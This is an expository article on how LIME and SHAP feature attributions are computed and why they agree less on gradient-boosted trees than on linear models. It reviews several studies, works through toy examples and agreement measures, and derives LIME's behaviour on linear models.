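# Why post-hoc explanations agree less on gradient-boosted trees than on linear models

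## What do LIME and SHAP compute, and when do two explanations agree?

Post-hoc explanation means working out which inputs drove a prediction made by an existing machine-learning model. For example, a bank may want to know why its model gave a loan applicant a low score. An explainer is a method that gives each input feature, such as income or debt, an attribution, which is a signed number for how much that feature contributed to the prediction. Sorting the attributions by size ranks the features.

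LIME and SHAP are the two best-known explainers, and they often rank features differently for the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use explainers at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one explainer on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that explainers disagreed. Many people think the problem is worse for gradient-boosted trees than for linear models. To judge whether they are right, we need to know fairly exactly what the models and the explainers compute.

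### Linear models and boosted trees

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Raising x₁ by one unit changes the output by w₁, wherever x₁ starts and whatever the other features are. For yes/no outcomes, logistic regression uses the same sum to compute the log-odds of a "yes", log(p/(1 − p)), which an S-shaped curve converts into the probability p. So a logistic regression is linear in the log-odds but not in the probability.

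A decision tree passes each row of data through a series of threshold tests, such as whether income exceeds 40,000, until the row reaches a leaf. Each leaf holds one number, which is the prediction for every row that reaches it. Because each test uses a single feature, the rows in a leaf lie in a box whose sides are parallel to the feature axes. The prediction is therefore piecewise constant, which means it is constant inside each box and jumps at the borders.

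Gradient boosting adds up many small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. *qshap* (2026) describes the procedure for squared error. It starts with the average of the target as the prediction. It then repeatedly computes the residuals (the true values minus the current predictions), fits a tree to them, and adds the tree's output, multiplied by a fraction called the learning rate, to the predictions.

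*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses a toy model in which disease risk is 80 for a person with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. Each of the four symptom combinations makes up a quarter of the data, so the average risk is 20. If boosting were trained on these risks, it would start by predicting 20 for everyone, leaving residuals of +60 for people with both symptoms and −20 for the rest. A two-level tree can match these residuals exactly. With a learning rate of 0.1, adding this tree moves the predictions to 26 and 18. The next tree is fitted to residuals of 54 and −18, and after enough rounds the predictions come close to 80 and 0.

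Every tree is a list of boxes with a constant in each, so the whole boosted model is a sum of constants that switch on inside their boxes:

f(x) = c₀ + c₁·1[x in B₁] + c₂·1[x in B₂] + … + c_K·1[x in B_K]

Here 1[…] equals one when the row lies in the box and zero otherwise. The toy model needs only one box, 80·1[fever and cough], but real models need far more. One benchmark model for a housing dataset in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) has 1,000 trees with about 3,700 leaves each, or some 3.7 million boxes.

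If every box had borders in only one feature, the sum would be an additive model, meaning a sum of one-feature functions. A linear model is an additive model in which each function is a straight line. Boxes with borders in two or more features create interactions, which are parts of the output that depend on several features jointly. In the toy model, for example, fever adds 80 to the risk of someone with a cough and nothing to the risk of someone without one.

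### How LIME works

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which approximates any model near one instance with a surrogate simple enough to read, usually a linear model. LIME picks the surrogate that minimises a weighted squared error against the original model's outputs, plus a penalty for complexity.

The original paper dealt mainly with text and images, but the public software package also handles tables. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out what it does by default with numerical features:

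1. Split each feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data, and record the mean and standard deviation of the training values in each bin.
2. Make 5,000 artificial rows. For each feature separately, pick one of the four bins at random, then draw a value from a normal distribution with that bin's mean and standard deviation, cut off at the bin's edges.
3. Recode each artificial row as zeros and ones, with zⱼ = 1 if feature j landed in the same bin as the instance and zⱼ = 0 if it landed elsewhere.
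4. Run the model on the artificial rows, using the drawn values and not the zeros and ones. For a classifier, record the predicted probability.
5. Give each row the weight exp(−k/2ν²), where k is the number of features whose bin differs from the instance's and ν is a width parameter.
6. Fit a linear model from the zeros and ones to the recorded outputs by weighted least squares, with a small ridge penalty that hardly matters at this sample size. The coefficients are the attributions.

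The kernel width determines how local the explanation is. The LIME documentation gives the default as 0.75√d for d features. Garreau and von Luxburg give √(0.75d), which is a little wider, and *LIME and Neighborhood* reports that the R version uses √d. Even at 0.75√d, the explanation is not very local. An artificial row with k features whose bins differ from the instance's gets weight exp(−k/(1.125d)), so a row that shares no bin with the instance still counts 0.41 times as much as one that shares every bin. A typical row, with three quarters of its features in other bins, counts 0.51 times as much.

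A coefficient roughly measures how much higher the model's output is when the feature stays in the instance's bin than when it moves to one of the other three, while the remaining features also vary. Garreau and von Luxburg derived the exact value that each coefficient approaches as the number of artificial rows grows. The instance affects this value only through its bins, so two applicants who share a bin on every feature get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model scores them differently.

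If users switch off binning, the package draws each feature from a normal distribution centred on its training mean, or on the instance if the user chooses that, and fits the surrogate to the standardised values. Each coefficient is then a slope rather than a comparison between bins. Readers therefore cannot tell which of these a study calculated with LIME unless it reports this setting. The package also reports at most ten features unless the user raises the limit, which matters when comparing explanations.

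### The Shapley value

SHAP computes attributions using a rule from cooperative game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. In SHAP, the players are the features and the payoff is the model's output. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) made Shapley's rule the common basis for a family of explainers.

The rule needs a number v(S) for every subset S of the features, namely the expected output when only the features in S are known. The usual way to get it is to fix the features in S at the instance's values, draw the others from background data (a set of reference rows), and average the model's outputs. The attribution of feature i, out of M features, is then

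φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

with the sum running over all subsets S that leave out i. The second bracket is what feature i adds once the features in S are in place. The first bracket, as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain, is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when the features arrive in random order. The Shapley value is therefore feature i's average contribution over all orders of arrival.

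For a patient with both symptoms in the toy model, the expected risk is 20 when neither symptom is known. It is 40 when only the fever is known, because half of the comparable people also have a cough. By symmetry, it is also 40 when only the cough is known. When both are known, it is 80.

- If fever arrives first, it adds 20 and cough then adds 40.
- If cough arrives first, it adds 20 and fever then adds 40.

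Each feature's contribution averages 30. The two attributions add up to 60, the difference between the average risk of 20 and the patient's 80. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that, for a fixed v, Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy it along with two other conditions. The first is that a missing feature gets zero. The second is that when the model changes, a feature's attribution can fall only if the feature now adds less to at least one subset.

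The proviso about v matters because changing the background data can change the attributions. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the model x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the only background row, each feature gets an attribution of 1/2. With (1, 0) instead, the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both results are correct because each explains the same prediction relative to a different starting point.

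### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

The formula calls for v on every subset, and 20 features already have more than a million subsets. KernelSHAP gets around this with a regression. Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are also the coefficients of a weighted linear fit in which each data point is a subset, written as a row of zeros and ones, and the target is v(S). A subset with s features present gets the weight

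(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full subset, which forces the fit through the average prediction and through the actual one. KernelSHAP runs this regression on a sample of subsets when there are too many to enumerate. It needs only the ability to run the model, so it works on any kind.

LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a weighted linear model to zeros and ones, but their weights differ. LIME's weights fall steadily as more features move away from the instance. With five features, KernelSHAP gives a weight of 0.2 to each subset with one or four features present and 0.067 to each subset with two or three. A zero in binned LIME also stands for a value from another bin, while a zero in KernelSHAP stands for a draw from the background data, which may well land in the instance's own bin.

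In the toy model, KernelSHAP's surrogate must pass through 20 and 80, and it gives fever and cough 30 each. LIME treats each answer to a yes/no feature as a bin. With its default width and a large sample, LIME's attribution works out to 48.7 for each symptom. Its surrogate doesn't have to match the real prediction, and for this patient it predicts 67.8 instead of 80.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee also describe a second version of the model, in which a cough adds 10 to the risk with or without a fever. SHAP now attributes 30 to fever and 35 to cough, while LIME attributes 48.7 to fever and 58.7 to cough. The values differ substantially, but both methods rank cough first.

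TreeSHAP computes Shapley values from the structure of the trees and needs no sampled subsets. To find v(S) for one tree, it sends the instance down from the root. Where the tree splits on a feature in S, the calculation follows the instance's own branch. Where it splits on an absent feature, the calculation follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that went that way. (Another variant draws absent features from background data instead.)

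For a single box, this is a product, in the form that Wettenstein and colleagues use. The box's constant is multiplied by one factor for each feature. If the feature is present, the factor is one when the instance falls within the box's borders for that feature and zero otherwise. If the feature is absent, the factor is the share of training rows that fall within those borders. In the toy model, this gives 80 × ½ × ½ = 20 with nothing known and 80 × 1 × ½ = 40 with the fever known, the same values as before.

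Repeating the walk for every subset would be too slow, because the work doubles with each added feature. Lundberg, Erion and Lee's algorithm makes one pass through the tree and tracks what proportion of the subsets of each size reaches each leaf, so its running time grows with the square of the tree's depth. Their implementation took 0.08 seconds to explain a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features. The Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values, so the results for single trees add up to the result for the boosted model.

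TreeSHAP also gives the same answer on every run. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with KernelSHAP, whose estimates vary between runs because it samples subsets. In 2026, Wettenstein and colleagues replaced the TreeSHAP code in XGBoost, a widely used boosting library, with a reformulation that ran 1.06 to 10.59 times faster on ordinary processors in their benchmarks.

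### Measures of agreement

LIME's coefficients and SHAP's attributions measure different things, so comparing the raw numbers makes little sense. Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 24 said that such values are not directly comparable. They wanted explanations to agree on which features matter most, the order of those features and the direction of their effects. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures, each of which equals 1 when two explanations match. The first four use only each explanation's top k features by absolute attribution.

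- **Feature agreement**, or top-k feature overlap, is the share of the k features that appear in both top-k lists.
- **Top-k rank agreement** is the share that appear in both lists at the same position. The paper calls it plain "rank agreement", but that phrase also serves as a general name for how closely two explanations order the features.
- **Sign agreement** is the share that appear in both lists with the same sign.
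- **Signed rank agreement** requires the same position and the same sign.
- **Spearman correlation** compares the positions of all features, or of a chosen set. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(M(M² − 1)), where d is the difference between a feature's two positions. It runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones.
- **Pairwise rank agreement** is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

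Suppose two explainers rank the five features of a loan model as follows.

| Feature | Position in explanation A | Position in explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 1 |
| Debt | 2 | 3 |
| Age | 3 | 4 |
| Savings | 4 | 2 |
| Years in job | 5 | 5 |

The top-three lists share income and debt, so the top-3 feature overlap is 2/3, or 0.67. Only income holds the same position in both lists, so the top-3 rank agreement is 1/3, or 0.33. Across all five features, the differences in position are 0, 1, 1, 2 and 0. Their squares add up to 6, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.70.

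This pair of explanations scores 0.67 on top-3 overlap, 0.33 on top-3 rank agreement and 0.70 on Spearman correlation, but the scores expected by chance differ. Two random orderings of five features would average 0.6, 0.2 and 0, respectively. The overlap is therefore barely better than chance. The Spearman correlation is much further above its chance average, although with only five features, about one random pair in nine would score at least as high.

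A published top-k agreement score from one dataset is a poor guide to agreement on a dataset with a different number of features. Krishna and colleagues used k = 5 on COMPAS, which describes criminal defendants by seven features. Any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement there cannot fall below 0.6, and random rankings would average 0.71.

### Different explainers, or different models?

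People also call explanations inconsistent when one explainer gives different results for different models. In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) trained four models to identify people who had had a heart attack, using ten features of 1,500 people from the UK Biobank, a large health study. They then ran SHAP on each model. The top three features were fairly similar across models, but the order of the rest varied. Body mass index came last for the decision tree and logistic regression, seventh for a support vector machine, and third for LightGBM, another implementation of gradient-boosted trees. LIME's output for a single person also changed with the model. Alcohol consumption counted towards a heart attack in two models and against it in the other two.

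None of this is necessarily a fault in SHAP or LIME, because models with similar accuracy can rely on different features, and a faithful explainer should then rank features differently for each model. The comparison also doesn't test whether LIME and SHAP agree about the LightGBM model.

Testing whether explanations agree less on boosted trees means running LIME and SHAP on the same model and instance, scoring how well their rankings match, and averaging the scores over many instances. The claim is that this average is lower for boosted trees than for a linear model trained on the same data. Comparing a SHAP ranking from the linear model with a LIME ranking from the trees would mix differences between explainers with differences between models, and no agreement score could separate them.

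## Do explanations really agree less on boosted trees than on linear models?

Explanations probably do agree less on boosted trees than on linear models, but the evidence is thin. Only one of the studies discussed here reports LIME–SHAP agreement scores for both a linear model and boosted trees, and its results depend on the agreement measure. The others either pool their results across model types, leave out one of the two types, or change the explainer along with the model.

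### Four models and six explainers

After their interviews, Krishna and colleagues trained four types of model separately on COMPAS and German Credit. German Credit contains 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants and labels each applicant as high or low risk. The models were a logistic regression, a neural network with four hidden layers, a random forest (which averages trees grown independently of one another) and gradient-boosted trees. The forest and the boosted model each had 50 trees.

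The six explainers were LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on the gradient, the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature. One of the four uses the gradient directly, one multiplies it by the feature's value, and two average gradients over many points.

Krishna and colleagues report that disagreement for the neural network was similar to or stronger than for logistic regression, and that it was similar for the random forest and the boosted trees. They suggest from this that disagreement may grow with a model's complexity, since a complex model is harder to approximate with a simple surrogate. But neither comparison is between a tree model and a linear one, so citing the paper for the claim about boosted trees goes beyond what it found.

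The overall results can't fill that gap, because Krishna and colleagues didn't run the same explainers on every model. They ran the gradient-based methods only on logistic regression and the neural network, since a tree model's output is flat almost everywhere, which makes its gradient useless. That leaves 15 pairs of explainers to compare for logistic regression and only one, LIME with KernelSHAP, for boosted trees.

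Several of the 15 pairs disagree strongly on every model, including the linear one. For instance, the plain gradient ranks the features of a logistic regression in the same order for every defendant, because the order depends only on the weights. Multiplying the gradient by the feature values changes the order from one defendant to the next. An average over all 15 pairs could therefore make the linear model look worse than the trees. A fair comparison uses only LIME and KernelSHAP. Krishna and colleagues plotted that pair for each model, but they don't discuss how its agreement differs between logistic regression and boosted trees.

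They raised the number of samples until the attributions stopped changing much, which took 3,000 artificial rows for LIME. On COMPAS, KernelSHAP covered all 128 subsets of the seven features, so its Shapley values were exact. Random variation between runs therefore probably accounts for little of the disagreement they measured.

The two datasets are a limited test, though, because the boosted trees predicted no better than logistic regression on either one. They were right 83% of the time on COMPAS, compared with 84% for logistic regression, and 69% of the time on German Credit, compared with 74%. Disagreement could well be greater on data where boosting has a clear advantage, because the trees would then depend more on structure that a linear model can't represent.

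Another result in the same paper counts against complexity as the main cause. Krishna and colleagues ran LIME and KernelSHAP on ResNet-18, an image-recognition network far more complex than 50 small trees, and found an average Spearman correlation of 0.90 and feature agreement of 0.95. The features were image regions from maps that outline whole objects, so a typical image probably had only a handful. On news articles, where every word was a feature, most pairs of explainers put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. Both models were neural networks, and the number of features seems a likelier reason for the difference than complexity.

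### The bond-default study

The most direct support for the claim comes from Zhang, Chen and Tian (2025), in *A Method for Evaluating the Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They trained four models to predict which of 6,471 bond issuers would default in 2019, using 16 features such as return on assets, debt ratios and the auditor's opinion. They held back a fifth of the issuers, ran LIME and SHAP on those, and averaged each feature's attributions to get two lists of 16 numbers for each model, one from LIME and one from SHAP.

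Zhang and colleagues compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other, 0 when the two are unrelated and −1 when they are exactly opposed. The similarity was 0.35 for logistic regression, 0.17 for a single decision tree, 0.14 for a random forest and −0.02 for XGBoost. They propose this score as a measure of how interpretable a model is, and note that the order matches the usual intuition.

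Averaging signed attributions is a poor way to test the claim, even though the order matches it. Suppose high debt raises the predicted risk by five points for half the issuers, and low debt lowers it by five points for the other half. The average attribution for debt is zero, even if LIME and SHAP agree about every issuer. Two explainers can also have similar averages while disagreeing about most individual cases.

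SHAP averages are especially hard to interpret for a linear model, where each feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the instance's value and the background average. Over the background data, these values average zero for every feature. Over a test set, the average mostly reflects how the test issuers differ from the background rows, and a few issuers with extreme accounts can dominate it.

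That may well have happened here. For logistic regression, growth in core income has an average SHAP attribution of 23.48. The next largest is −3.73, and 13 of the 16 attributions are below 1 in size. (A value of 23.48 can't be a change in probability, so SHAP was presumably explaining the log-odds, whereas LIME normally explains probabilities.) Cosine similarity gives most weight to the largest numbers, so this one feature largely determines the linear model's score.

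The averages that Zhang and colleagues publish are enough to compute other measures:

| Measure, from the averaged attributions | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, all 16 features | 0.35 | −0.02 |
| Cosine similarity without income growth | −0.49 | −0.02 |
| Features with the same sign in both lists | 8 | 11 |
| Spearman correlation of absolute values, all 16 features | 0.80 | 0.07 |
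| Spearman correlation without the audit opinion | 0.81 | 0.30 |

Without income growth, the linear model's cosine similarity falls to −0.49, well below that of XGBoost. The signs don't support the claim either. Zhang and colleagues write that LIME and SHAP gave the same sign for nine features of the logistic regression and only three of XGBoost, but their tables show eight for the logistic regression and eleven for XGBoost.

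LIME and SHAP do agree less on XGBoost, where the Spearman correlation between their feature rankings is 0.07, compared with 0.80 for logistic regression. One huge value can't dominate this measure because it uses only ranks. Part of the gap comes from the audit opinion, which LIME ranks first for XGBoost and SHAP ranks last, with an average of zero. Leaving that feature out raises XGBoost's correlation to 0.30, still far below the linear model's 0.81.

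The two models also differ in how much they learned. Only 50 of the 6,471 issuers defaulted, so the test set probably contained about ten defaulters. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.64, meaning that it gave a random defaulter a higher risk than a random non-defaulter 64% of the time, where 50% is guessing. XGBoost's AUC was 0.99. This difference doesn't invalidate the comparison, because LIME and SHAP can agree or disagree about a bad model as well as a good one. But the gap in agreement could come from how much each model had learned, and not only from the type of model. The study also used one dataset, one split and one model of each type, so we can't tell how much the scores would vary.

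### Differences between datasets

Kim's 2026 comparison is much better designed for this question. It covers logistic regression, a random forest and two kinds of boosted trees (XGBoost and LightGBM), each on three datasets: Heart Disease (270 patients), German Credit (1,000 applicants) and Adult Census (48,842 people).

Kim reports Spearman correlations between SHAP and LIME ranging from 0.92 on Heart Disease to −0.47 on Adult Census, and concludes that agreement depends on the dataset and has no general level. The abstract gives this range by dataset and not by model, so the two extremes may come from different models. We therefore can't tell from it whether the two methods agreed less on boosted trees than on logistic regression for any of the three datasets.

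Even so, the correlation varied by 1.39 from best to worst, nearly twice the gap of 0.73 between logistic regression and XGBoost in the bond study's rankings. If datasets differ this much, a gap between two models on a single dataset is weak evidence about the models in general.

Kim also measured how stable each explainer was. In high-dimensional settings, LIME's feature ranks had a coefficient of variation of 0.40, so their standard deviation was 40% of their mean. Its top-three lists had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.52. Jaccard similarity is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one, so two lists of three that share two features score 0.50. SHAP's coefficient of variation stayed below 0.14 in all conditions.

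LIME's instability lowers its agreement with SHAP, but instability alone would pull the correlation towards zero, not down to −0.47. Something more systematic probably separated the two explainers on Adult Census. Kim's other comparisons suggest that LIME was the outlier, because SHAP's rankings correlated at 0.55 to 0.90 with those from partial dependence plots, a much simpler method that shows how the model's average output changes as one feature varies.

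SHAP was also sensitive to correlated features. When Kim added an artificial feature that had a correlation of 0.9 with an existing one, the feature SHAP had ranked first on Heart Disease dropped to seventh. This is a change in one explainer's output, not a disagreement between two, but it suggests that a dataset's mix of features can matter as much as the type of model.

### A fraud model with no linear counterpart

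Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, measured agreement between explanations of a model that an online retailer used to detect payment fraud. Their main aim was to test whether explanations helped professional analysts make better decisions. The model was a variant of a random forest, so the results concern trees but not boosted ones, and the study included no linear model for comparison.

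Each explanation listed the six features with the largest attributions, out of 111. On average, LIME and TreeSHAP shared 41.0% of these, or about two and a half features per transaction. Two random sets of six would share only 5.4% on average.

TreeSHAP shared 53.0% of its features with TreeInterpreter, an explainer that follows the instance's path down each tree and attributes each change in the average prediction to the feature tested at that step. Neither method uses random sampling, so different definitions of attribution can produce a lot of disagreement on a tree model even without random noise. LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5% of their features.

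LIME's explanations also varied much less from one transaction to the next. It used only 34 of the 111 features overall, and one feature appeared in 89.7% of its explanations. SHAP used 89 features and TreeInterpreter 107. LIME seems to have described what influenced the model in general, while the other two responded more to the details of each payment. We can't tell from the study whether LIME would have behaved differently on a linear model for the same payments.

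### Studies that change the model as well

A clinical study included both linear models and boosted trees but can't separate their effects on agreement. In *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR*, Brankovic, Huang and colleagues used records from two Australian hospitals to predict children's readmissions and the deterioration of adult patients. They trained a logistic regression, an XGBoost model and a neural network, then compared the top features according to the regression's coefficients, SHAP and Deep Taylor Decomposition, a method for neural networks. Agreement was generally poor to moderate.

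Each of the three explanations appears to describe a different model. For readmission, the coefficients and SHAP share three of their top five features, while SHAP and Deep Taylor Decomposition share one. Brankovic and colleagues recognise that differences between the models may be a cause of the disagreement. With only one explainer per model, the effect of the model can't be separated from the effect of the explainer.

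Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, deliberately studied how the type of model affects explanations. A hypothesis class is the set of functions a type of model can represent, such as all linear functions. The study trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, then compared the models' SHAP rankings on the test instances where all five predicted the same label. Over 93,510 comparisons, the average Spearman correlation was 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the logistic regression.

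The comparison uses only SHAP and varies the model, so it does not prove that explanations are less consistent on trees. Both correlations would be the same whether LIME agreed with SHAP perfectly on each model or not at all.

Even as a comparison of models, the design is flawed because Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression. Each tree–linear pair therefore differs in both the model and the version of SHAP, while a tree–tree pair differs only in the model. KernelSHAP's random sampling doesn't seem to matter much, since its variance between runs was 0.007, compared with 0.145 between models. But the two versions can use different background data or explain outputs on different scales.

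A smaller test with LIME on both kinds of model gives some idea of how much this could matter. On five of the datasets, the average correlation was 0.66 between two tree models and 0.58 between a tree model and the linear one, a gap of 0.08 compared with 0.26 in the main study. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME fitting a linear surrogate to every model, which hides some of their differences. That is plausible, but the mismatch between TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP could also have inflated the gap in the main study, and the five datasets may not be typical of the 24.

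Thackshanaramana relies most on an experiment in which all the models trained on the same rows. Explanations from two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, with no variation, while those from XGBoost and logistic regression had a correlation of 0.37. The score was probably perfect because the two XGBoost models were identical. With default settings, XGBoost uses every row and every feature for each tree, so changing the seed normally has no effect. Agreement between different boosting libraries is a more realistic benchmark. In the main study, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost had correlations of 0.71 to 0.73 with one another, and 0.59 to 0.61 with the random forest.

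Thackshanaramana ran both SHAP and LIME on five datasets, which provided nearly everything needed to measure how well the two methods agree on each model, but the paper reports only comparisons between models.

### How the number of features distorts the comparison

Agreement scores change with the number of features, which is easy to mistake for an effect of the model. Part of the change is due to chance, since random rankings match more often when there are fewer features. Krishna and colleagues found lower top-k rank agreement on German Credit than on COMPAS for both logistic regression and the neural network. They suggest that the larger number of possible feature rankings in German Credit is one cause.

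The 41% overlap in the fraud study is about 38% of the way from random agreement to perfect agreement. Two explainers would need an 82% overlap to match that on COMPAS, where random top-five lists share 71% of their features.

Spearman correlation averages zero for random rankings, however many features there are, so it doesn't have this problem. But it counts unimportant features as fully as important ones. Suppose that two explainers agree perfectly on the five most important features and put all the others in random order:

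| Number of features | Top-5 feature overlap | Expected Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.14 |

A user who reads only the top five features would see no disagreement in any of these cases. But Spearman correlation over all features would show near-perfect agreement in the first case and almost none in the last.

This can put boosted trees at a disadvantage even when both models train on the same columns. An ordinary logistic regression gives every feature some weight, so both explainers have a real effect to rank. Boosted trees may never split on an unhelpful feature. TreeSHAP then gives that feature zero, while LIME typically gives it a small coefficient that depends on the random draw. If a boosted model uses five of 20 features and the explainers agree on the order of all five, the Spearman correlation is still only 0.76, entirely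 because of the 15 features the model ignores.

The way a study encodes categories can have a similar effect. Adult Census originally has 14 features, just one more than the usual version of Heart Disease. Kim calls it high-dimensional, presumably because each category, such as an occupation, has become a separate yes/no column. Logistic regression needs this step, but some boosting libraries can take the categories as they are. A study that used a different format for each model would be comparing agreement on a long list of features for logistic regression with agreement on a short list for boosted trees.

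The evidence on how much the number of features matters in practice is mixed. Kim found the worst agreement on the dataset with the most columns. In Thackshanaramana's comparisons between models, agreement fell as the number of features rose, though the correlation was weak (−0.25). Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) tested five explainers on problems where the correct explanation was known, and the explainers became less accurate as features increased, especially LIME. But in the journal version of their paper, Krishna and colleagues looked at neural networks on datasets with 7 to 128 features and saw no drastic change in disagreement.

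None of these studies contradicts the claim that explanations agree less on boosted trees, but the only direct support is one set of rankings from averaged attributions on one dataset. The claim seems likely, but the evidence is too limited to estimate the size of the gap. A good test would give the linear and boosted models the same columns, instances and output scale, and measure top-k overlap as well as Spearman correlation. It would calculate the difference between the two models within each dataset, then average those differences over many datasets. Kim's four models and three datasets would be a good start if the results were split by model.

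## Why do explanations nearly coincide on a linear model?

SHAP and LIME average over the other features differently, but on a linear model this doesn't matter because the other features' terms cancel out. With default settings, the two methods then differ mainly in how precisely they use the value of the feature being explained, so their rankings are usually close. Other settings or explainers can still produce a different ranking.

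### SHAP and gradients

If SHAP draws the absent features from background data regardless of the known values, the expected output of a linear model given the features in S is

v(S) = b + Σ wⱼxⱼ (over features in S) + Σ wⱼmeanⱼ (over the rest)

where meanⱼ is the feature's average in the background data. Adding feature i to S replaces wᵢmeanᵢ with wᵢxᵢ and leaves everything else alone. The feature therefore contributes the same amount whichever features arrived before it, and averaging over all orders of arrival changes nothing:

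φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − meanᵢ)

Lundberg and Lee call this Linear SHAP. They give the starting value as b, but it has to be the average prediction, b + Σ wⱼmeanⱼ, for the attributions to add up to the prediction. KernelSHAP can find these values exactly from a modest sample of subsets, because it fits a linear function of the zeros and ones that mark which features are present, and v(S) is already linear in them. The formula can fail for correlated features if SHAP draws the absent features' values conditional on the known ones.

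The gradient of a linear model with respect to feature j is the weight wⱼ for every instance. This weight depends on the feature's units. If a bank switches from recording income in dollars to thousands of dollars, the weight becomes 1,000 times larger, although no prediction changes. The SHAP attribution stays the same because xⱼ − meanⱼ shrinks by the same factor. *Explaining a model that uses standardized features*, a notebook in SHAP's documentation, relies on the more general fact that transforming features one at a time doesn't affect Shapley values.

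### What LIME returns

LIME's coefficients are harder to derive. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that with p bins per feature and d features, the coefficient of feature j approaches

βⱼ = c⁻ᵈ { −[pc/(pc − 1)] · E[π f(x)] + [p²c²/(pc − 1)] · E[π zⱼ f(x)] }

with c = 1/p + (1 − 1/p) · exp(−1/2ν²)

Here E is the average over artificial rows, π is a row's weight, ν is the kernel width, and zⱼ is 1 if the row shares the instance's bin on feature j and 0 otherwise.

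The formula is simpler than it looks. The average weight of a row is cᵈ, so the first expectation, divided by cᵈ, is the weighted average output over all rows. The second, after similar scaling, is the weighted average over rows that share the instance's bin on feature j. Rearranging gives

βⱼ = (weighted average output of rows in the instance's bin on j) − (weighted average output of all other rows)

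For the patient with fever and cough in the earlier toy model, these two averages are 48.7 and 0, so each symptom gets 48.7.

The result assumes that the model's output is bounded, that the surrogate has no ridge penalty, and that the instance lies within the range of the training data. With ten features and four bins, the proof guarantees a close match only beyond 10¹⁶ artificial rows. This bound is very pessimistic. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 100 times with its usual 5,000 rows on linear models with 10 and 20 features, and the average coefficients matched the theory.

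If the kernel is very wide, every row has a weight of about 1, and the formula becomes

βⱼ = [p/(p − 1)] · ( E[f(x) | x shares the instance's bin on j] − E[f(x)] )

This is the average output with feature j held in its bin, minus the overall average, multiplied by 4/3 when there are four bins. It approximates LIME's default behaviour well when there are many features. With ten features and a width of 0.75√d, moving one feature to another bin lowers a row's weight by only 8.5%, so the weighting raises the share of rows in the instance's bin on any given feature from 25% to just 26.7%.

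For a linear model, we don't even need the approximation. LIME draws each feature independently, and its weights are a product of one factor per feature. The other features therefore have the same weighted averages whether or not feature j is in the instance's bin, and their terms cancel in the subtraction. The other three bins all have the same weight, so the kernel width drops out too. What remains is Garreau and von Luxburg's result for linear models:

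βⱼ = wⱼ · (mean of the instance's bin − average of the other bins' means)

The bin means are taken over the values LIME draws, so they can differ slightly from the training means. We can also write the attribution as 4/3 · wⱼ · (mean of the instance's bin − average of all four bin means). Quartile bins hold equal shares of the data, so the average of the four means is close to the feature's overall mean. Default LIME on a linear model is therefore roughly SHAP, except that it rounds each feature's value to its bin mean and multiplies every attribution by 4/3. The multiplication can't affect the ranking, so any disagreement comes mostly from the rounding.

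LIME can use deciles instead of quartiles. The additional bins reduce rounding, which lowers the factor to 10/9 and brings the attributions closer to SHAP's.

Switching off binning changes the result much more. A linear model is still linear in the standardised features that LIME then uses, so the fit recovers it almost exactly:

βⱼ = wⱼsⱼ

Here sⱼ is the feature's standard deviation in the training data. The instance's own value no longer appears. In the discussion of a proposed code change, *Add an option of scaling data* (AdamBacon1257624653, 2018), the package's maintainer explained that the rescaling makes the weights of features on different scales comparable. This fixes the problem with units, but the coefficient still measures how strongly the model responds to a feature, not how far this instance's value moved the prediction.

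### A worked example

Suppose the model is f = 2x₁ + 3x₂, with both features uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Both features have a mean of 0, so for the prediction at (0.9, 0.3), SHAP attributes 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 to x₁ and 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 to x₂.

For LIME, the quartile bins have means of −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. x₁ = 0.9 is in the top bin, and the other three means average −0.25, so x₁ gets 2 × (0.75 + 0.25) = 2.0. x₂ = 0.3 is in the third bin, and the other three means average −0.083, so x₂ gets 3 × (0.25 + 0.083) = 1.0. The results without binning come from each feature's standard deviation, which is 0.577.

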